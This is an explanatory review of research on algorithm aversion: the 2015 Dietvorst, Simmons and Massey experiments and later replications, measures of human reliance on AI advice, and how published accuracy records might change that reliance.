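# Algorithm aversion after observed errors, and how published accuracy records change reliance on AI advisers

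## What counts as relying on an adviser too little or too much

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than on a human adviser or oneself, even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. Here, an algorithm is any rule, statistical model or AI system that produces a forecast, a classification or an answer, and an adviser is a person or algorithm whose answer a decision-maker may follow or ignore. An obvious way to build confidence in a good adviser is to publish its accuracy record, which shows how often, or by how much, it was wrong. But even a good adviser makes errors. If it is right on three questions in four, someone who reads 100 of its answers will see about 25 mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model forecast were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. An accurate record could therefore lead readers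 to rely too little on an adviser they would do better to follow, or to follow it in every case, including those where it is wrong.

The comparison between expert judgment and formulas is much older than AI advice. In a 1954 book on clinical versus statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether it is better to have a clinician judge a case or to put the same patient data through an equation. In 1979 Robyn Dawes argued that even crude equations that add up a few predictors with equal weights tend to do better than experts. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the equation almost always matched or beat the clinician. In a 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated the equation's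 average advantage at about 10%. Many results were near-ties, and the equation won by a substantial margin in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

People could see that an equation worked without understanding why, by scoring its predictions and the clinician's against what happened. This is also the main reason for proposing scored records as grounds for trusting AI advisers, since most users cannot inspect how these advisers work and often cannot check their answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a user may handle an AI's advice badly because of a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right, and that its accuracy on held-out data (cases kept back from its training) could correct that belief. Whether the user then follows the AI in the right cases has to be measured separately.

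### Choices, weights and switches

The crudest measure of reliance is an all-or-nothing choice between forecasters. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told students that an algorithm had a 70% chance of carrying out a service successfully and a human expert had a 60% chance, and paid them €4 if the one they chose succeeded. Choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the expert €2.40, so anyone who chose the expert gave up 40 cents in expectation. This design makes mistakes easy to spot, but it doesn't measure degrees of reluctance, because a student who leans slightly towards the human makes the same choice as one who would never use an algorithm.

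For numerical estimates researchers use a finer measure, the weight on advice. The user makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final one:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A user who first guesses that a house will sell for €300,000, sees advice of €400,000 and settles on €340,000 has put a weight of 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 on the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The best weight is usually in between, because averaging two estimates cancels part of the error in each. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is the user's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 0.5 if the user and adviser are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the user's. For the more accurate adviser,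 a weight of 0.4 is too little and a weight of 1 is slightly too much.

A question with two possible answers leaves no room for moving part of the way. There the usual measure is the share of disagreements in which the user switches to the adviser's answer, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the switch fraction:

switch fraction = switches to the adviser's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed

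The formula requires a first answer given before the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them collect one. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no such independent first step, and that people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it.

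The alternative is to count how often the final decision matches the advice, but that count includes every case where the user would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore concludes that reliance cannot be inferred when the user's first answer and the advice agree.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions alone and gets 60 right. An adviser gets 75 right on the same questions, and their errors are independent. Then both are right on 45 questions (0.60 × 0.75 × 100) and both are wrong on 10 (0.40 × 0.25 × 100). They disagree on the remaining 45, where the adviser is right 30 times and the user 15 times.

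A user who never looks at the advice will still agree with it on 55 questions, including 10 on which the adviser is wrong. Under a common scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 experiments, every final answer that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance. By that measure, this user over-relied on 10 of the adviser's 25 wrong answers without reading any of them.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore throw out the agreements and split the disagreements in two:

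relative AI reliance = cases in which the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched ÷ all cases in which the user was first wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user stayed ÷ all cases in which the user was first right and the advice wrong

In the example the first ratio runs over 30 questions and the second over 15. Five users who treat the disagreements differently come out like this:

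| Behaviour at the 45 disagreements | Times the user follows | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Follows two-thirds, at random | 30 | 67% | 33% | 70 |
| Follows 25 times, 20 of them rightly | 25 | 67% | 67% | 75 |
| Always follows | 45 | 100% | 0% | 75 |
| Follows exactly when the adviser is right | 30 | 100% | 100% | 90 |

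The second user can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong, so the best policy is to follow the 75% adviser every time. Instead, the user follows it in two-thirds of their disagreements because it is right in two-thirds of them, which may well feel reasonable. Each time the user overrules the adviser, the chance of being right is one in three, compared with two in three for following it, so overruling it on 15 questions loses five correct answers on average. In general, a user who follows a random share *s* of the disagreements gets 60 + 15*s* answers right, which is highest at *s* = 1. Schemmer and colleagues state the rule that, when nobody can detect the adviser's errors, users should always follow it if it is better than they are on average and never if it is worse.

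The same straight line appears in Schoeffer and colleagues, for a setting where users don't answer before seeing the advice. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a user who cannot tell good advice from bad follows 70% of it and overrules the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The article suggests thinking of under-reliance as following a smaller share of the advice than the AI's accuracy, and of over-reliance as following a larger share, because a perfect score in this example requires following exactly 70%. But a user who can't pick out the right 70% would be following too little at any level short of 100%.

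So how often a user follows advice does little to determine how accurate their decisions are. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time, a user who follows two-thirds of its advice can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct. Conversely, the third and fourth users in the table both get 75 right, although one is moderately good at selecting which advice to follow and the other doesn't select at all.

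A single score can hide whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in that ability.

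Whether someone relies too little on an adviser also depends on what they know. A user who knows that their own accuracy is 60% and the adviser's is 75% should always follow the adviser. But if they believe their own accuracy is 80%, they have a reason to ignore the adviser, and their mistake is in how they judge themselves. A study by He and colleagues of 249 people solving logic problems found that those who did poorly and overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI.

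### What the two ratios look like in an experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each participant classified 16 reviews, and after each first answer saw an AI's verdict and could revise. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted this as severe under-reliance combined with a good ability to reject wrong advice.

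The second half of that interpretation looks too generous. Someone who blindly follows a share *s* of the advice has a relative AI reliance of *s* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *s*, so the two always add up to 100%. Here they add up to a little over 101%. On these figures, the participants could hardly tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their original answers. In a second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI most, the ratios were 39% and 69%. These add up to about 108%, a small improvement on blind following.

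Whether participants relied on the AI too little depends on which accuracy figure is used. The model was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews in the study so that it was right on exactly half. Participants alone were right on about 55%. Following every verdict would therefore have slightly lowered their accuracy on these 16, though it would have worked very well on reviews in general. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, so it seems hard to blame them for relying on it too little or too much.

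The experiment also shows that trust reported in a questionnaire, an attitude, is different from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. The group with explanations took up correct advice more often than the group without, but average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. A person may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust an adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system agreed with its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, which leaves over 80% of the variation in agreement unexplained. A high rating also doesn't show whether the person followed good advice or bad.

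### Following too often, or in the wrong places

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance describe what happened when the user and the AI disagreed, but they do not show how much the user lost by following the AI at the wrong rate and how much by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker. They start with the reliance level, which is the probability that the user goes with the AI when the two disagree, and then compare four scores.

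The baseline is the better of the two simple policies, always going with the human answer or always with the AI's. In the example it is 75. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and each time picks the answer that is more likely to be right. If the questions contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90. The third score, the "mis-reliant" benchmark, belongs to a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did, but may choose the best cases for it. The fourth is the real user's score. Two losses follow:

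reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − user's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The user who followed 25 times, 20 of them rightly, got 75 answers correct. If all 25 switches had been right, the score would have been 45 + 25 + 15 = 85. The reliance loss is therefore (90 − 85) ÷ 15, or one third, and the discrimination loss is (85 − 75) ÷ 15, or two thirds. The user who always followed has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. The user who followed two-thirds of the time at random switched 30 times, which is the ideal number, so the reliance loss is zero and the whole shortfall of 20 answers comes from switching on the wrong questions.

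Suppose instead that the questions contain no clues. The ideal decision-maker can then do no better than follow the AI every time, so the benchmark drops to 75, the same as the baseline. The ratios now divide by zero, so we have to count correct answers instead. The user who follows the AI at random two-thirds of the time still gets 70, but choosing more carefully when to follow it could not have helped. All five lost answers come from following the AI too rarely. The user's behaviour and score are the same in both situations, so whether they under-relied depends on how much a careful reader could have learned from the questions.

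Separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it changes how one reads published results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting re-arrest, making people answer before they saw the advice brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal, but people became slightly worse at choosing when to follow the advice. In a third, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants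 that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers.

The calculation has a weakness when nearly every case is unique, because the data cannot be used to estimate how likely the AI was to be right on cases of that kind. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same outcomes they were analysing, which is close to giving it the answers. This sets the benchmark too high and probably inflates the discrimination loss. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, a method that errs in the opposite direction, so the direction of the findings is more secure than the exact size of the losses. The framework also covers only choices between two answers and would need extending to handle numerical estimates.

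An accuracy record that gives a single overall figure can correct a user's false belief about how good the adviser is, and so reduce the loss from following it too seldom or too often. But because the figure is the same for every question, it does not show which answers are likely to be wrong. At most, it helps users who already have some sense of where the adviser is less reliable and can weigh that sense against its average accuracy.

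### Two senses of "algorithm aversion"

The meaning of "algorithm aversion" has drifted. Filiz and colleagues collected two dozen definitions from papers published between 2015 and 2021, and these describe different phenomena. Some require that the person has seen the algorithm make mistakes, while others require only that people prefer a human even though the algorithm performs better. A 2019 paper by Commerford and colleagues defines it as discounting advice more heavily when it comes from a computer, even if the advice is otherwise identical, which requires neither a visible error nor a superior algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore complained in a footnote that the influential 2015 paper was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but later authors cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general.

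Filiz and colleagues prefer a strict definition, under which people show algorithm aversion only if they clearly know that the algorithm is superior and still decline to use it. The advantage is that every case that qualifies is a mistake, at least in terms of money. But the definition excludes most ordinary situations, where nobody has told the user how the algorithm compares with the alternative, and those are the situations where publishing an accuracy record could make a difference.

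The following chapters use "algorithm aversion" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means relying on an algorithm less than on a human adviser or oneself even though the algorithm is at least as accurate, for any reason and whether or not one has seen it err. In the narrow sense, it means doing so after seeing the algorithm err, which an experiment can establish only by comparing people who saw the errors with people who did not. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Someone can show both appreciation and narrow aversion by favouring the algorithm at first and abandoning it after seeing its first mistakes.

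## The 2015 experiments: people bet less on a model after seeing its forecasts

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies. Four of them compared people who had seen a statistical model's forecasts with people who had not. Participants forecast real outcomes from real data, then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or the model's. The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five studies.

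### Two tasks and four kinds of practice

Study 1 had 361 participants, who acted as MBA admissions officers in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and the parents' education, and estimated the applicant's percentile among classmates on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect, employer prestige and later job success. The researchers told all participants that the admissions office had a sophisticated model, built by "thoughtful analysts" from the records of hundreds of past students.

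The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The control group had no practice. The human group forecast 15 applicants and learned the true percentile after each one. The model group made no forecasts, but saw the model's forecast and the true percentile for 15 applicants. The model-and-human group made their own forecasts and, after each one, saw their forecast, the model's forecast and the true percentile. Participants earned no money for practice.

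Participants then made ten paid forecasts, worth $1 each if they fell within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They couldn't average the two or switch between them for different applicants, so the design measures how much people rely on the model overall, but not whether they can tell when it is right. After each paid forecast, participants also guessed whether their own estimate or the model's was closer. These guesses could help answer that second question, but Dietvorst and colleagues treated them as exploratory and did not discuss them.

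The other studies changed parts of this design. Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human group and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people, ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and used a new task. Participants estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers, using five facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports. They practised on ten states and then made one paid forecast, earning $1 for a perfect answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

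Study 4 used the MBA task again with 354 new people. The researchers matched each of them with someone from Study 1 and showed them exactly what that person had seen. This time, participants chose between the model and the stranger they were matched with.

In the MBA task, the model missed by 22 to 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27 to 29. If applicants' true percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time would miss by 25 on average, so the model did slightly better than a constant guess and the participants slightly worse. The model did much better in the airline task, where it missed by about 4.4 ranks, roughly half the participants' error of about 8.4. Always guessing the middle rank would miss by about 12.5.

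### How people bet

The data are public, and two pieces of online teaching material about experiments, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, rerun the analyses of Study 1 and Study 3b. Their counts of people who bet on the model are these:

| Practice before the choice | Study 1 (MBA applicants) | Study 3b (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
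| Own forecasts only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model's forecasts only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In Study 3b, 57% of people who had not seen the model forecast bet on it (302 of 528), compared with 43% of those who had (217 of 508). The difference is 14.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20. If seeing the model forecast had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in a million. In Study 1, the shares were 64% and 24%, a difference of 40 points, with an interval of roughly 30 to 49.

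The effect is real in both tasks, but nearly three times as large in one as in the other. We can't say why, because the studies differed in their participants, stakes, number of practice cases and model quality. It seems relevant that the larger drop came with the model that was barely better than a constant guess.

Practice at forecasting had no detectable effect on whether people bet on the model. In Study 3b, people who practised saw that their own forecasts typically missed by eight ranks, yet only 51% of them bet on the model, against 49% of those who hadn't practised.

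Seeing the model's errors explains only part of the under-reliance on it. In Study 3b, 57% of people who had seen the model forecast bet on the human, but so did 43% of those who had not. On those figures, seeing the forecasts accounts for about a quarter of the first group's bets on the human. In Study 1 the shares were 76% and 36%, so it accounts for slightly more than half. The rest is aversion in the broad sense, or simple overconfidence, and was there from the start. Even so, most people who had not seen the model forecast bet on it, which looks more like algorithm appreciation than aversion.

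Pride in one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the aversion. In Study 4, participants who had seen the model forecast were again less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though the alternative was now a stranger's forecasts. Across all groups, participants were more willing to bet on the model than those in Study 1 had been. Dietvorst and colleagues tentatively suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm might replace, but they are cautious because the comparison is between separate experiments.

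Every group in Study 2 had seen the model, so the study can't show aversion in the narrow sense. It does show that the payment rule matters, since people were least willing to bet on the model when any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth earned the dollar. Under this easier rule, people were more confident in themselves than under the others (3.20 compared with 2.67 on a five-point scale), but no more confident in the model.

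### People who had seen the model win

The most quoted finding is that people abandoned the model even after seeing it forecast more accurately than the human. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in the model-and-human groups (82%) saw the model make a smaller average error than the human during practice.

That percentage combines people who had quite different experiences. The group sizes in the paper's significance tests imply that, among people who saw both forecasters in these MBA studies, 61 of 90 in Study 1 and 60 of 89 in Study 4 had seen the model outperform the human, so about a third had not. In the airline studies, 92 of 99 and 230 of 255 had seen the model do better.

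Dietvorst and colleagues reran their analyses with only the people who had seen the model outperform the human. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, these people were still significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen its forecasts. In Study 3a, the difference was not significant (p = .111). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

Combining the published test results with the counts also gives the betting rates for these people. In Study 1, 19 of the 61 who had seen the model win bet on it (31%), compared with 2 of the 29 who had not (7%). In Study 3b, the figures were 103 of 230 (45%) and 3 of 25 (12%). These comparisons are not randomised, since people who beat the model may differ from those who lost to it, and the groups of 29 and 25 are small. But they suggest that participants paid a good deal of attention to who was winning.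 Even so, those who had seen the model win bet on it less often than people who had seen nothing (45% against 57% in Study 3b).

Dietvorst and colleagues say in a footnote that they ran Study 3b because some similar studies, run before Study 3a, had given weaker results. This is another reason to think the effect in the airline task is modest. Study 3b had two and a half times as many people as Study 3a, so the effect in that task is very unlikely to be a fluke. But a figure nearer 14 points than 40 is a better starting estimate of how strongly people react to the errors of a clearly superior model.

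### Was it a mistake to lose confidence?

After making their choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.6 among people who had. In Study 3b, the figures were about 3.7 and 3.35. Confidence in the human stayed between 2.8 and 2.9 in all four groups of Study 3b, and seeing the human's forecasts lowered it significantly only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's, even when the person's are larger.

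Some of that loss of confidence was justified. In Study 1, the control group, which had heard about a sophisticated model but seen none of its results, guessed on average that 47% of its forecasts would land within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 of a possible $10, so the true figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, and people who had seen both forecasters guessed 37%. Both groups still overestimated the model, but by less than the control group. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15 or 16, and it got six.

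People also lowered their expectations of themselves, which the confidence ratings don't show. In Study 3b, the control group expected to place almost 17 states perfectly, while those who had practised making their own forecasts expected about eight. The true figure was about two. Practice cut people's expectations of themselves by about half, and watching the model cut their expectations of the model by about the same proportion. On this question, at least, people do not appear to have learned more from the model's errors than from their own.

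Participants can be right to lose confidence in the model and still have no reason to switch to a less accurate forecaster. If a participant expected the model to hit 47% of the time and learns that it hits 18%, the model is still the better bet as long as the human hits only 14%.

In Study 1, participants who had seen only the model's forecasts estimated its hit rate at 28% and their own at 33%. Given those estimates, betting on themselves made sense. But they had seen the model's misses and none of their own, which partly corrected their estimate of the model and left their estimate of themselves uncorrected. An accuracy record that covers the algorithm but not the alternative could mislead readers in the same way.

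That explanation doesn't fit people who had seen both sets of forecasts. In Study 1, they estimated the model's hit rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet 77% bet on themselves. In Study 3b, they thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average and they missed by 8.3, yet 58% bet on themselves. These are group averages, so some individuals may well have believed they were better than the model. People may also have adjusted their answers to fit their bets, because the questions came after the choice. More direct evidence comes from people who rated their confidence in the two forecasters equally. Most of them chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

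### What 15 cases can teach

The results count more strongly against participants if practice clearly showed them that the model was better. In Study 1 the model's ten paid forecasts earned $1.78 on average and the human's $1.38. At those rates, 15 practice applicants would produce about 2.7 hits for the model and 2.1 for the participant, a difference that is very hard to notice. If we treat the hits as independent, about 52% of participants would see the model score more hits, 19% would see a tie and 29% would see themselves score more.

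So someone who counted hits would have had only a slightly better than even chance of seeing the model ahead. Average error is a better guide, but even by that measure only about two-thirds of the model-and-human group saw the model do better. Participants in Study 1 also learned only after practice that they would be paid for hits within five percentiles.

People who began by favouring the model, and then saw it do slightly better than they did, had weak evidence in its favour and no good reason to leave it. But such weak evidence also limits what we can infer about any individual. A participant who scored three hits to the model's two, and then bet on themselves, was relying too much on a small sample, and perhaps not reacting to algorithms as such.

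Betting against the model was much harder to justify in the airline task. The model's average error was about half the participants', nine in ten of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and participants knew the payment rule before practice began. In the paid round, the model's forecasts were worth 49 cents on average and the participants' own were worth 30 cents. The effect was therefore largest in the study where people learned least from practice, and much smaller where the evidence was clear.

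### Replications and repeated decisions

The reruns of Studies 1 and 3b reproduce the published forecast errors, bonuses and test results. For the rest of the paper, *Reproducing the original findings* reports an automated check that found no inconsistencies among the printed statistics.

The 2015 paper has been cited far more often than it has been replicated. Google Scholar listed 1,359 citations in February 2023, according to *Selecting a study for replication*. *Replication report resources*, a companion plan for repeating Study 3b, names only one published replication, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, and describes its effect as similar in size. The replication again used the airline task on Mechanical Turk. Of the people who had seen no forecasts, 67% bet on the model, compared with 47% of those who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's. In Study 3b, the figures for the same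 two groups were 54% and 42%, so the drop was, if anything, larger in the replication.

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* reports four experiments by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman. One directly replicated a study they call "influential" and again found algorithm aversion, which seems to have been partly due to mistakes that even a layperson could confidently recognise.

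The findings that contradict the 2015 pattern come from experiments in which people decide repeatedly. In the original design, a participant makes one choice for all the paid rounds and doesn't learn during them whether it was a good one. Most people who use a forecasting tool, by contrast, can change their minds the next day.

Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could follow an algorithm or their own judgment. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm less after it erred than they increased it after erring themselves, the opposite of what would be expected if people punished an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own. Lin then ran a laboratory experiment in which participants were more forgiving of the human in one-shot choices, as in the 2015 experiments, but more forgiving of the algorithm in repeated choices.

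This seriously limits the original finding, because it suggests that the same kind of feedback can reduce or increase reliance depending on whether people get to choose again. The laboratory result is the stronger evidence here, because patients who use a dosing algorithm over a long period have had time to learn what it does well, unlike students or online workers using a model for the first time.

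A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked participants to forecast river levels in ten rounds. Each forecast determined the height of a sandbag dam and affected the participant's pay. All participants received the same advice, but half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert. The first round's advice was so bad that following it cost 30% of the starting budget, while the advice in the other nine rounds was good.

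After the bad first round, participants did not reduce their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's, and over the later rounds their use of the algorithm's advice grew more. Across the experiment, they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31. The final data included only 87 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop immediately after the error. It also differs too much from the 2015 studies to count as a failed replication. For instance, participants could move part of the way towards the advice instead of having to choose one forecaster permanently.

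In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues had people predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with the help of an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Participants usually did significantly worse than that on their own. They learned the outcome after every round, so they saw the algorithm fail about 12 times. Their aversion to it declined as the rounds went on, and they became better at judging their own ability. Forty rounds show much more clearly than 10 or 15 whether the person or the algorithm predicts better, and the money at stake in each round gave people a reason to keep track.

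### Errors shown one at a time

In the 2015 experiments, participants in the model-and-human groups saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true value after each practice case. This was quite unlike a published accuracy record. The researchers gave no running average, no count of who had been closer and no final table comparing the two forecasters. To work out which forecaster had the lower average error in Study 1, a participant had to remember or estimate 30 errors and average two sets of 15. A single miss of 60 percentiles would have been much easier to remember than an average advantage of 3.5 percentiles.

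Nobody told participants how the model had performed over a larger number of cases. They were told in general terms that it was sophisticated, and some groups then saw a short, noisy sample of its forecasts. The experiments therefore test the effect of observed accuracy, but not of stated accuracy, such as an average error over several hundred forecasts printed next to the human figure. The river-level experiment was closer to a test of stated accuracy, because each piece of advice came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. This may be one reason why a single disastrous forecast had so little effect there, but we can't tell, because nobody saw the advice without the summary.

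Dietvorst and colleagues concluded more broadly that people will be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see them err. Their example was the 2012 US presidential election, when journalists celebrated Nate Silver's forecasting model for calling all 50 states correctly. They doubted that the enthusiasm would carry over to models whose imperfections were visible. Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing errors at all, but the participants who saw both forecasters had to work out the comparison for themselves. A record of the airline task could have told them that the model missed by an average of 4.4 ranks and people by 8.3. None of the 2015 participants saw such a summary before betting.

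## Why an algorithm's errors weigh more than a person's, and what softens the reaction

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people might judge an algorithm harshly for errors they would tolerate in a person. People may expect machines to be almost perfect, so any mistake shocks them. They may believe that a person learns from a mistake while an algorithm will repeat it. Or they may care more about getting an almost exact answer than about average error, and think a person is more likely to give one. A published error rate could correct an expectation of near-perfection, but it wouldn't show whether the algorithm is improving, and a low average error won't persuade someone who wants almost exact answers.

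### The expectation that machines are perfect

Madhavan and Wiegmann argued in 2007 that people expect automation to be perfect and other people to be fallible. On this view, a mistake overturns what people believed about a machine but not what they believed about a person. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Leffrang and colleagues draw on, had earlier argued that people remember a machine's mistake because they did not expect it.

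A good test shows people identical mistakes and varies only who made them. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes such an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which people made 14 forecasts about managing surgical operations. The advice they received was good until the sixth forecast, when it was far off. People then cut their use of the advice more when it came from a computer than when the same advice came from a person.

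Renier and colleagues measured opinions rather than reliance. They asked 880 people to read about a man wrongly refused a job or a mortgage, and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed their checks. On a five-point scale, acceptance of the error averaged 2.59 when an algorithm had made it and 2.81 when a human had. The difference was real but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Participants were much keener to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44), but the two actions aren't equivalent, since firing someone takes away their livelihood. They also blamed the algorithm less than the human.

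If high expectations cause the harsher reaction, it should be harsher still when people hear that the algorithm outperforms humans. Renier and colleagues told some participants that algorithms do the task better than humans, and others that they do it equally well. The two groups found the algorithm's error about equally acceptable and felt similarly bad about it. But the experiment did not measure expectations, so the statements may not have changed them.

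People also seem to expect less than perfection from algorithms. In the 2015 airline task, even people who had not seen the model's forecasts expected it to miss the exact rank of many states. Leffrang and colleagues asked participants about their expectations before the river-level experiment began, and found no obvious difference between the algorithm and the human expert. In that experiment the bad forecast came first, and it reduced use of the algorithm no more than use of the expert. In Prahl and Van Swol's experiment, by contrast, the computer had already given five good forecasts before the bad one. The reaction may depend less on a general belief that machines are perfect than on the expectations people form after a run of good forecasts.

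Stating the error rate in advance should make errors less surprising. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 2,014 people predicted students' test scores. Instead of their own forecasts, some could use an algorithm's and others could use an earlier participant's. Everyone was told that the forecasts on offer missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who could not adjust those forecasts, 46% of those offered the algorithm's chose to use them, compared with 21% of those offered another person's. People who read the same average error for both apparently did not hold it against the algorithm more than against the person. However, they had not seen either forecaster make a mistake.

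### The belief that algorithms do not learn

An early draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports that participants in the 2015 experiments thought algorithms were better than human forecasters at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and detecting exceptions to the rule. Someone who believes this has reason to judge an algorithm's error more harshly, because a person who misjudged one student may do better with the next, while a fixed formula will repeat the mistake with similar students.

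That reasoning is partly sound, because a formula with fixed weights does repeat its errors. But its average error over many past cases already includes the repeated ones, so the reasoning justifies choosing the person only if the person will improve enough to become more accurate than the formula.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tested whether evidence of learning helps. In an objective, non-personal task, people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers that were new to them, but treated the two kinds differently once they were familiar with an adviser and had seen it err. Demonstrating that the adviser could learn offset this effect, so visible improvement seems able to restore use. A "learning" label alone may also help, as *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that people are willing to use algorithms labelled this way.

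Seeing an adviser's errors shrink is a better reason to rely on it than seeing it labeled as improving. If its errors are shrinking, its past average understates its current accuracy, and people are right to follow it more. But a label could increase reliance on a system that stopped improving long ago. A monthly accuracy record would show readers whether the system is still improving, which a single average for the whole period would hide.

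Beliefs about learning may also explain why participants in the river-level experiment used the algorithm's advice more in later rounds. The algorithm made one terrible forecast followed by nine good ones, which looks very much like learning from a mistake. Leffrang and colleagues suggest instead that participants were sceptical of the algorithm at first and became less so after good experiences with it. Their data fit either explanation.

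### The wish for an exact answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error. For example, the gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the gap between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*). Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

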